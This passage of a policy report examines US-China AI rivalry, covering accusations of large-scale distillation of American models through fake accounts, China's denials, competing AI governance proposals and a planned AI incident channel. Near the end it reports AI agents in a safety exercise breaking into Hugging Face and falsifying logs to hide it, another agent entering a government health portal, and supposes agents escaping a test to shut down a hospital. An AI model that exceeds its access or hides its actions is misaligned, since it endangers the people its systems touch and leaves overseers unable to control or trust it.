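The estimates differ partly because people measure different things. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites test results in which the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. But a model can score within 2 per cent of a rival and still be six months behind, especially on a test that is easy for both. Most comparisons also cover only models that the public can use, so China looks closer than it is when an American company keeps its best model to itself.

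### How distillation works

To train a student model by distillation, a developer sends many questions to a teacher model and uses its answers as training data. Written-out reasoning is especially valuable because it teaches the student a method as well as an answer. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts.

AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models to make the cheaper Flash versions (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the senators that distillation cannot copy a whole model because the customer never gets the weights. It lets a developer speed up or skip part of the work, chiefly producing good training data.

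The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's rules. American companies forbid customers from using their models' answers to train rival products, and Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China.

### The American accusations

The most detailed company evidence came first, in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent, although DeepSeek worried Washington most. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer. Others asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and Party leaders, probably to train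 DeepSeek's models to avoid such subjects.

Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Outsiders have not seen the records, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies, supports chip controls, and argued that Chinese progress had wrongly persuaded people that the controls were failing. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity on their own services, and Toner judged the evidence strong.

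The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, three weeks before Trump went to Beijing. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill to list the companies responsible and allow sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

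On 8 September, a few weeks before Xi was due in Washington, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", as quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

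The agencies listed the models each company had targeted. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, for instance, that they accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data.

According to SecureWorld's summary, the DeepSeek campaign contributed to V3 and R1, but most of the American models on DeepSeek's list, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out months after R1. They could have helped with the updated versions that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but not with the original R1, which shocked Washington that January. Only the older GPT-4 models on the list could have contributed to it. The agencies' evidence is therefore stronger on what Chinese companies did in 2025 and 2026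 than on how DeepSeek built R1.

### China's denial

The Chinese government rejected the accusations each time. In September the commerce ministry called them groundless and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It also said distillation was common, including in the United States, and that the accusations showed "anxiety and double standards".

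The ministry was right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts and broken terms of use. It is also an odd argument to make if the companies did nothing. The charge of double standards is stronger. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training models on their work without permission. A Chinese official can fairly ask why using a chatbot's text this way is called theft when using a novelist's is called innovation.

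### Does copying help China overtake?

The American agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Toner doubted that it was even the main reason Chinese companies had kept up. She told the Senate that Chinese researchers were innovative and that basing policy on theft alone would be a mistake. The public evidence fits her view better, because it shows how much text the companies took but not how much worse their models would have been without it.

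If the agencies are right, their finding also weakens the fear that China will take the lead in AI, because a company that depends on copying a stronger model will find it hard to pass that model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this point on the day of the advisory, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Earlier in the year he had called China getting ahead "the biggest risk to AI". Officials can hold both views if they think that copying today will fund independent research later. A Chinese company might also take much of the world market with a model that is six months old and far cheaper. But heavy distillation is evidence that Chinese companies depend on American models, so officials who cite it to show a plan to displace the United States need a further argument.

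### Company conduct or state direction

The agencies accused the Chinese government of knowing about the activity, a much weaker charge than ordering it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* found this caution notable in a document so specific about everything else. SecureWorld saw no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory, and CyberScoop summarised the agencies as saying that China's leaders tacitly encouraged the activity.

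It is also easy to show that officials in Beijing knew about the campaigns. Sacks publicly accused DeepSeek in early 2025 and Anthropic published its figures a year later, so any official who read the news knew by then. It would mean more if they had known before the Americans exposed the campaigns.

Much of what the Americans described looks like companies trying to save money. Developers shared premium subscriptions across teams and sent each request by the cheapest route. MiniMax's activity matched its public schedule for new products. The companies also bought access through resellers whose services, according to SecureWorld, got around both Chinese and American restrictions. A campaign run by the Chinese state would have had little need to evade Chinese rules, though one ministry may not know what another permits.

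Yusuf Mahmood, a witness at a House hearing in April 2026, took the opposite view, saying that a Communist Party "desperate to usurp American leadership" had emboldened both companies and state-backed operatives. The best support for a state role is a Reuters investigation from July, which found that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of leading American models to train Chinese systems for defence (summarised in Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*). Those researchers work for the state, so the finding is evidence that part of the state distils American models, but not that the state told Moonshot or Alibaba to do so.

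An instruction from a ministry, public money paying for the accounts, or fierce commercial rivals pooling the data they had extracted would suggest that Beijing directed the companies. Separate systems, duplicated effort and targets that followed each company's next product would suggest that the companies acted on their own. If Beijing closed down the resellers or punished a company after the exposure, that would count against tacit encouragement. Denial or silence would be weaker evidence, since a government would probably defend its leading companies in public whether or not it had directed them.

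Lieberthal and Wang warned in 2012 that each country saw the other as more coordinated than it was. Six companies using the same technique may have independently found the same solution to a shared problem, though they can easily look like one campaign.

### How American companies look from China

American AI companies gave Chinese observers reasons for suspicion in the same months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and other software. ASIS International reported that Anthropic shared the model with only about 40 organisations, all in the United States and Britain, so that they could repair their systems. A Chinese bank that ran the same software as an American one would have the same flaws but could not use Mythos to find them. The research firm IDC China warned that the lack of early access could open a "generational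 gap" between Chinese and Western cyber defences, according to The Business Times.

Anthropic had reason to be cautious, because a model that can find flaws can help a criminal exploit them. At first it also left out organisations in most countries friendly to the United States, which counts against reading the decision as a move against China. But a bank in Tokyo, unlike a Chinese one, could hope for access later. Anthropic refuses to sell Claude to companies in China or to their foreign subsidiaries, citing national security. So caution explains why the list was short better than it explains why Chinese organisations had no prospect of joining it.

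The Chinese government said little about Mythos at the time, so the alarm came mostly from analysts. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that Americans see AI as something dangerous whose spread they must contain, while the Chinese see containment as an attack on a general-purpose technology.

A second dispute followed in the summer, after reports that Anthropic had experimented with ways to identify people in China who were using Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic bans sales to China, so it has to find out where its customers are, and it had just accused Chinese competitors of using thousands of fake accounts. But to a programmer in Shanghai, the reports meant that an American tool on a work computer might be checking who was using it. A year earlier, Chinese regulators had raised a similar fear about tracking features in Nvidia's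 chips.

Zhang sees the two disputes as part of a pattern in which Washington turns commercial quarrels into security matters, as it did with Huawei and TikTok. Zhang also notes that leading AI companies now work more closely with the American government, and that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving it a 5 per cent stake. Beijing may find it as hard to separate an American company from the American state as Washington finds it to separate DeepSeek from the Party.

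The September advisory probably made this worse. The three agencies advised AI companies to give suspected distillers subtly poorer answers without telling them. The secrecy makes sense as a defence, because a distiller who knew would switch accounts. But The Next Web objected that ordinary customers could get worse answers by mistake without knowing it. Chinese engineers who already suspected hidden sabotage in American technology could now cite a US government advisory that recommended a form of it.

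### Whether China is in the same race

How much a six-month gap matters depends on what the two countries are racing towards. Many American AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Some expect superintelligence, AI far beyond any human, to follow soon afterwards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first could overpower everyone else the "dominance doctrine". People who hold this belief have to treat every capable Chinese model as a possible step towards China displacing the United States.

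The American government talks as if there is a race. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump later said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The plan promised to remove regulations that slowed companies down. According to the plan, the winner would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The race it describes is for markets and power, and a country could win it without building superintelligence.

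The best evidence that China is in the race comes from its companies. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that AGI was now its primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Liang has also named AGI as DeepSeek's goal. In March 2025 OpenAI, which was asking for lighter regulation at the time, told the US government that the Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches the State Council's 2017 plan, but the plan did not mention a race to superintelligence.

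In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, examined the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. He concluded that it was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and largely agree. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not obviously talk or act as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They also note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which have something to gain from it.

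Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, accepts that the two countries compete but thinks they have different goals. American companies focus on building the most powerful models, while China puts more effort into using AI throughout its economy. Zhang's account of cheap models and wide adoption supports this.

Neither argument settles what China wants. Rendall and colleagues qualify their claim with the words "at any rate in public", and a government that hoped to win such a race would have good reason to keep quiet about it. People in China invoke the race too. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, finds people in both countries using the rivalry to argue against regulation. The chip shortage may also explain some of the Chinese preference for cheap, practical models. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek tried and failed to train V4 on Huawei's chips, which delayed the model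 considerably, and that a Chinese technology blogger said V4 was limited to text because of shortages of computing power and cash. A company with those shortages can want superintelligence as much as OpenAI does and still appear to have different goals.

Rendall and colleagues take the H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently either. But they warn that China might start racing if it came to believe the American story of a race, which Chinese officials have heard from an American president.

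The companies' stated goals and the government's plans may also differ. Alibaba's ambitions are good evidence about Alibaba, just as OpenAI's are about OpenAI. The Chinese state would reveal more about its own plans if it gave a few companies most of the country's scarce chips for one very large training run, at the expense of the factories and apps it says it cares about. Secrecy would be another sign. Publishing the weights of a model that is six months behind gives away little, but a company that believed in the dominance doctrine would not publish the weights of a model that had taken the lead. If Delangue's forecast is right, a Chinese company could have a leading model by the end of 2027 and have to decide whether to publish it.

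## Offers of AI talks and common rules, and why each side doubts them

A government that offers talks on AI safety may want to reduce a danger it shares with its rival. It may also want to slow the rival down, impress other countries or find out what the rival knows. China and the United States have both made such offers since 2023, and each has tended to suspect the other of the less friendly motives.

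### China's proposals

The UN Security Council first met to discuss AI on 18 July 2023. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, said that AI must stay safe and controllable and that people should always be able to halt a system at a critical moment. He wanted developing countries to share equally in the technology and in making its rules. He also accused certain developed countries of building exclusive clubs to preserve their technological dominance and of deliberately obstructing other countries' progress. He did not name the United States, but it had imposed the first broad controls on AI chips nine months earlier.

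Three months later, Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. Under these principles, governments should test AI systems according to their risk, and developers should keep them under human control. Companies that sell AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of their customers' countries. The initiative opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, and it supports discussing a new international AI body within the UN.

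Many American safety researchers would accept the parts of this list about testing and human control. If Washington agreed to the part about supply, the chip controls would end. The list could have come from a government frightened of AI or from one that mainly wanted chips. The sovereignty clause also suits a government that censors its own chatbots and would not want a foreign company or an international body to interfere.

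China made more specific proposals in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A new action plan covered data centres, electricity supply, open-source software, technical standards and help for poorer countries. Its safety section called for risk testing, shared information about threats and emergency arrangements. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Chinese officials wanted to base in Shanghai. Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. By September 2026 China had launched the organisation.

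### The American reading

Three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration published its own AI Action Plan, in which it promised to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write rules and standards for AI. That September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to bring AI under central control.

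The administration objected to global rules for AI no matter who wrote them, and it also objected because it expected China to try to write them. It would probably have stayed out of a Swiss organisation with the same powers, so its refusal to support WAICO is weak evidence of how much it fears displacement.

More evidence supports the suspicion that China wants to lead. WAICO resembles the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Rush Doshi counts among the institutions China built to gain influence of its own. Dawn described Xi's APEC speech as an effort to position China as an alternative to the United States. Governments that get training, cheap models and data centres through a body in Shanghai will have a reason to support China when the body votes on standards.

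But any country that founds an international organisation gains influence from it, and the United States has founded more of them than any other country. It would be more telling if WAICO's rules required nothing of China. If they required Chinese developers to report accidents or let foreigners test their models before release, Beijing would be accepting limits on itself. American sceptics expect WAICO mostly to hand out training and Chinese software, which would earn China gratitude while giving up little.

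The two governments have sometimes supported each other's proposals. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries build their AI skills. Both resolutions were non-binding, which made them easy to support.

### Clubs without China

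The Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian reports a common Chinese view that the American efforts form an exclusive system of rules and technological alliances, and that the talk of security hides an intention to contain China. Xiao argues that some countries are settling the rules among allies, and that this makes managing global risks less effective because it leaves out many of the countries that matter.

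China is missing from several of these groups. The G7 wrote a code of conduct for advanced AI developers in 2023. China was not a founding member of the network of government AI safety institutes that the United States brought together in November 2024. In December 2025 Washington set up Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that coordinate their supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that some people in American policy circles took WAICO to be China's answer to Pax Silica.

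The Chinese complaint fits some of these groups better than others because their purposes differ. Pax Silica leaves China out because it is partly meant to reduce dependence on China. The safety institutes test whether models can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, so they have an ordinary security reason not to share all of this work with a rival. That reason doesn't apply to a code of conduct about labelling AI-generated images. A clear counterexample to the complaint is the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain invited China, which signed the same declaration as the United States.

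### The talks of 2024

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, less than a month after the United States tightened the chip controls for the first time. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and the foreign ministry official in charge of relations with North America led the Chinese delegation.

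The American delegation wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and raised concerns about China's misuse of it. The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry and said the UN should be the main place for making rules. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round. An American could conclude that Beijing had used a safety meeting to lobby against export controls, while a Chinese participant could reply that the Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of AI but not the harm their own restrictions were causing.

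The talks still came before the one clear commitment of the Biden years. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had been asking China for such a commitment since at least that May. Both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. But it covers only the decision to launch, and leaves each country free to use AI in the radars and other systems that would warn its leader of an attack.

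### From Beijing to Washington

The two governments held no official AI talks for more than two years after Geneva. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start again, but by early September their officials had not met. Xiao blamed both governments. Washington wanted to discuss the shared risks of frontier AI while it added sanctions and export controls. Beijing kept asking for technical discussions free of politics but had not published an agenda or any specific aims, which left the Americans to propose most of the topics.

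The summer was also a poor time to begin talks. In June the Trump administration treated AI safety as a matter of national security in an executive order and a presidential memorandum. A quarrel over distillation followed, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's national database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using it. The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on security grounds.

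Officials finally met in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News, reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who run the trade negotiations, co-chaired it.

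Diplomats and national security officials ran the 2024 talks. The trade negotiators at least meet regularly and have the authority to strike bargains, so the AI dialogue is less likely to lapse after one round. The drawback is that if He Lifeng and Bessent discuss soybeans, rare earths and AI accidents in the same week, either might withhold agreement on a warning system to win concessions on the other issues.

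### What the two governments agreed in September

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September and held a summit with Trump on the 24th. A White House fact sheet said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on AI risks and benefits, and had agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two results.

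The American and Chinese accounts differ slightly. The Americans said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese said it would be in November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but Xinhua wrote only of artificial intelligence. The term could cause confusion later, because researchers use it only for a kind of AI that does not yet exist. An official who took it in that sense could claim that no incident had ever qualified.

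The governments had agreed to create a channel but had not yet done so. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify a call, or what information each side would share.

China's foreign ministry said that the two sides would also sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The ministry gave few details, and the memorandum is not specifically about AI.

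### Around the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to use the new dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted them to discuss keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the same speech and describes the warning channel as still being established. Bessent's remarks about testing went further than the September fact sheet, but they were an American expectation, not a joint commitment.

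Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of rented AI chips. Xi nevertheless told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The next day, Bessent said on American television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would extend the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to all major military operations.

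The evidence for this agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, found that the Chinese foreign ministry had mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Bessent's account may well be accurate, since a general remark by Xi about human control could have led to a more specific exchange. But Beijing has not publicly endorsed the military part, although it did endorse the nuclear statement.

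Neither government has explained what counts as human involvement. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, an officer could press a button in the morning and leave hundreds of drones to choose their own targets until evening. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

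United Daily News reported in November that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for their next AI dialogue. Three days before that date, Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December, public reports had not made clear whether the meeting took place, and neither government had announced that the warning channel was working. The Straits Times noted that the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

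### Why Americans doubt China's offers

After the September summit, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". CBS News also quotes him as saying that the American lead was at least a year and perhaps two, and that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to the other side.

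There is some logic to this. A country that is behind gains if both stop, because the leader loses its chance to pull further ahead. It gains even more if only the leader stops, and many Americans expect that to happen. Journalists, courts and employees would expose an American company that broke an agreed limit, while a Chinese company's breach might stay hidden. If Chinese models are only about six months behind, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a six-month American pause that China ignored would use up the whole lead.

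The results of September would not slow American companies, however, because neither a phone line for accidents nor an exchange of views delays a training run. The fear of slowing down is an argument against a pause or an international licensing system, and China had not publicly asked the United States for either in these talks. Beijing's failure to publish an agenda is also weak evidence against Trump's explanation, since a government that wanted to use the dialogue to slow American companies would eventually have to propose something that slowed them.

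Trump was still suspicious of common rules in November. At the APEC summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he told Fox News the same week that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should write its own. That would allow officials to share information on safety but not to write joint rules.

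Americans also doubt whether anyone in Beijing would answer the phone. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's Asia adviser, said in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

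The ministry's explanation shows that the problem in 2023 was Chinese leaders' choice not to talk, rather than a technical or staffing failure. Some Chinese strategists argue that a crisis hotline is like a seat belt for a reckless driver, because it makes American forces feel safe enough to keep operating close to China's coast. Others in the Chinese system may lack permission to answer. An officer who answers in a crisis has to say something, and he may not yet know what the leadership wants him to say.

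An AI incident may be easier to discuss than a collision off Hainan. Chinese officials think American planes shouldn't be there, so helping to manage the risk of collisions feels like accepting the flights. They have no comparable reason to let a runaway AI program keep running. But if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's systems during a quarrel over Taiwan, the leadership would probably suspect an attack and might again decide that the atmosphere was wrong for talks.

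### Why Chinese participants doubt America's offers

The main Chinese suspicion is that American talk of AI "safety" is a cover for technological containment. American officials have given security reasons for every extension of the chip controls, so an official in Beijing who hears them raise safety in a dialogue on AI risk will wonder what new restriction it will be used to justify.

The choice of negotiators makes this worse. Bessent leads the American side, and his department helped write the November rule on rented chips. He Lifeng's team would therefore be discussing safe development with people who had just tried to reduce the computing power Chinese developers can use. Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using (The Straits Times). To a Chinese listener, this means that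 safety depends on China staying behind.

American policy at home is the best evidence that the concern about AI safety is real. The June documents promoted tests of frontier models and careful deployment by American companies, which would be unnecessary if the administration cared about safety only as a weapon against China. The offer to share testing methods would also be odd from a government that wanted Chinese AI to fail, since finding faults before release helps developers improve their products. But officials can sincerely fear AI and still find that fear useful when they want to restrict a rival.

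The Cold War suggests that rivals can agree on safety measures even while one tries to hold the other back. Washington and its allies kept an embargo on high technology for the Soviet bloc while the superpowers set up a hotline and agreed on rules for encounters at sea. Soviet leaders could correctly believe that the embargo was meant to keep their country behind and still use the hotline, which was meant to prevent an accidental war. Similarly, a Chinese official can agree to report a dangerous accident without first deciding whether the chip controls are containment.

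To make dialogue easier, Xiao asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. The United States fell short of this standard in the autumn of 2026. It issued the distillation advisory shortly before Xi's visit to Washington and the November chip rule shortly before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Trust before rules, or rules before trust

Xiao thinks the two countries also disagree about the role of trust. In Western traditions of security, governments build trust gradually through rules, mechanisms and transparency. In Chinese diplomacy, trust is usually a condition for cooperation rather than a result of it. If Xiao is right, an American who proposes rules despite the distrust expects them to help, while his Chinese counterpart thinks trust should have come first. Kenneth Lieberthal and Wang Jisi noted a similar difference in 2012. American officials wanted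 to start with practical problems, while Chinese officials wanted to agree first on how to describe the relationship.

Several episodes support the claim. China cut off several military talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. Both times, Beijing treated communication about dangers as something the United States could lose by behaving badly. At a summit in May 2026, the two presidents adopted the phrase "strategic stability" and agreed to talk about AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun later presented the AI dialogue as part of building a relationship of strategic stability, according to a Japanese-language report by Xinhua.

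Other episodes are hard to reconcile with the claim that trust is a condition for cooperation. China agreed to the nuclear statement in November 2024, when few people in either capital would have said trust was growing. It agreed to the incident channel less than three weeks after the distillation advisory, and Xi was still calling for more coordination on AI three days after the chip rule.

China's conduct looks more consistent if its government uses talks as a reward and suspends them as a penalty. It suspended talks in 2022 and 2024 over Taiwan, the issue on which it most wants to deter the United States. Despite tighter chip controls, it agreed to AI talks in 2023 and discussed AI in 2026, when it also wanted to preserve a trade truce. On this explanation, China's willingness to talk depends more on what it wants to punish and hopes to gain than on how much it trusts the United States.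 But the record is short, and China's refusal to take a call over the balloon had nothing to do with Taiwan.

Xiao's contrast also oversimplifies the Western approach. Trump did not want to open up American technology because the United States was ahead, and no trust-building mechanism would change that lead. More than a decade earlier, Congress had barred joint work with China in space because it did not trust China, which is the approach Xiao describes as Chinese.

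Xiao does not think this difference rules out cooperation. Xiao calls strategic trust in AI unrealistic for now, but argues that the technology is changing the usual Chinese logic, because an AI system that escapes control can do damage across borders whatever governments think of each other. Cooperation would aim to make misjudgment less likely, not to create trust. In September Xiao still thought official talks would need a "minimum level of mutual confidence", a much weaker requirement than trust and perhaps a fair description of what the two governments had.

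### Cooperation that does not need trust

The most practical proposal is for each government to tell the other quickly about a dangerous AI accident, and recent accidents show why. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. Xiao adds that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the Hugging Face incident.

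Suppose instead that AI agents had escaped a Shanghai company's test and shut down an American hospital. Investigators in Washington would trace the intrusion to China and have very little time to decide whether it was an attack. A quick message from Beijing might stop the United States from retaliating, but first the company would have to notice the escape and report it to the Chinese government, which would have to judge the incident serious enough to pass on and know whom to call.

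Both countries would need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle this. Triolo thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, limited to incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Under Triolo's threshold, the two governments would call each other often enough for officials to get used to the phone line, while under Chan's, calls would be so rare that nobody could be sure the line worked.

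Xiao would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build something more formal later. Companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI, but only governments can manage an international crisis, so the contacts would need quick access to engineers.

A warning line works better if callers don't have to fear punishment. Under a well-tested system in American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not enforce flying rules, and they often avoid a penalty by doing so. The United States and China have no neutral body to receive such reports. A Chinese official who reported an escaped AI agent would give Washington a reason to sanction the company responsible, and an American official who reported one might see it in the Global Times the next day. A no-blame line would require both governments to promise not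 to publish reports or base penalties on them. Either could break that promise, but the breach would be obvious and the calls would stop.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction matters because a state that had launched an attack could report it as an accident, though the other side would not have to believe the report. A false notice would name a company and describe a fault, which investigators could compare with the evidence from the hospital's computers. A state caught lying could no longer rely on the line when it had a real accident to report. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

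Sharing tests is harder. Before releasing a model, developers check whether it will help a user make a weapon or attack a network, and whether it will deceive the people supervising it. A second laboratory might spot a danger the first one missed. But the questions in a weapons test can be dangerous, and a rival who knows exactly what a test covers can train a model to pass it. The two governments could avoid much of this risk by comparing methods and keeping the questions secret.

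The two countries would also start from unequal positions. An American laboratory can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models because their weights are secret. China would therefore learn more from an exchange about models, and the United States would learn more from one about how Chinese companies decide that a model is safe to release. This gives both countries some reason to take part, but also gives American sceptics a reason to keep the exchange small.

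Xiao thinks talks would best begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals, since neither government wants them to have better weapons. The two countries could agree on lists of infrastructure that AI-enabled cyber operations must not touch. Xiao also suggests discussing children's safety and the effects of AI on jobs, which are less sensitive. Talks on these subjects would let officials get to know each other, but success would reveal little about whether they could handle a crisis.

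Expectations in Washington are low. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University described a simple conversation about risk as "the low-hanging fruit" (VOA).

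### The argument against AI arms control

Michaela Dodge, an American defence analyst, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist, have argued against AI arms control, agreements that would limit what AI systems states may build or how they may use them. Opponents usually object first that compliance is hard to verify. A treaty protects a country only if it can detect cheating by the other side, and a government could copy, hide or alter a trained model in minutes. Even inspectors who found the model would have to judge what the government meant to do with it.

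Their best historical case is the treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections, and a vaccine laboratory looks much like a biological weapons laboratory. A democracy that complied with a similar AI treaty could fall behind a rival that cheated, and might not find out until a war.

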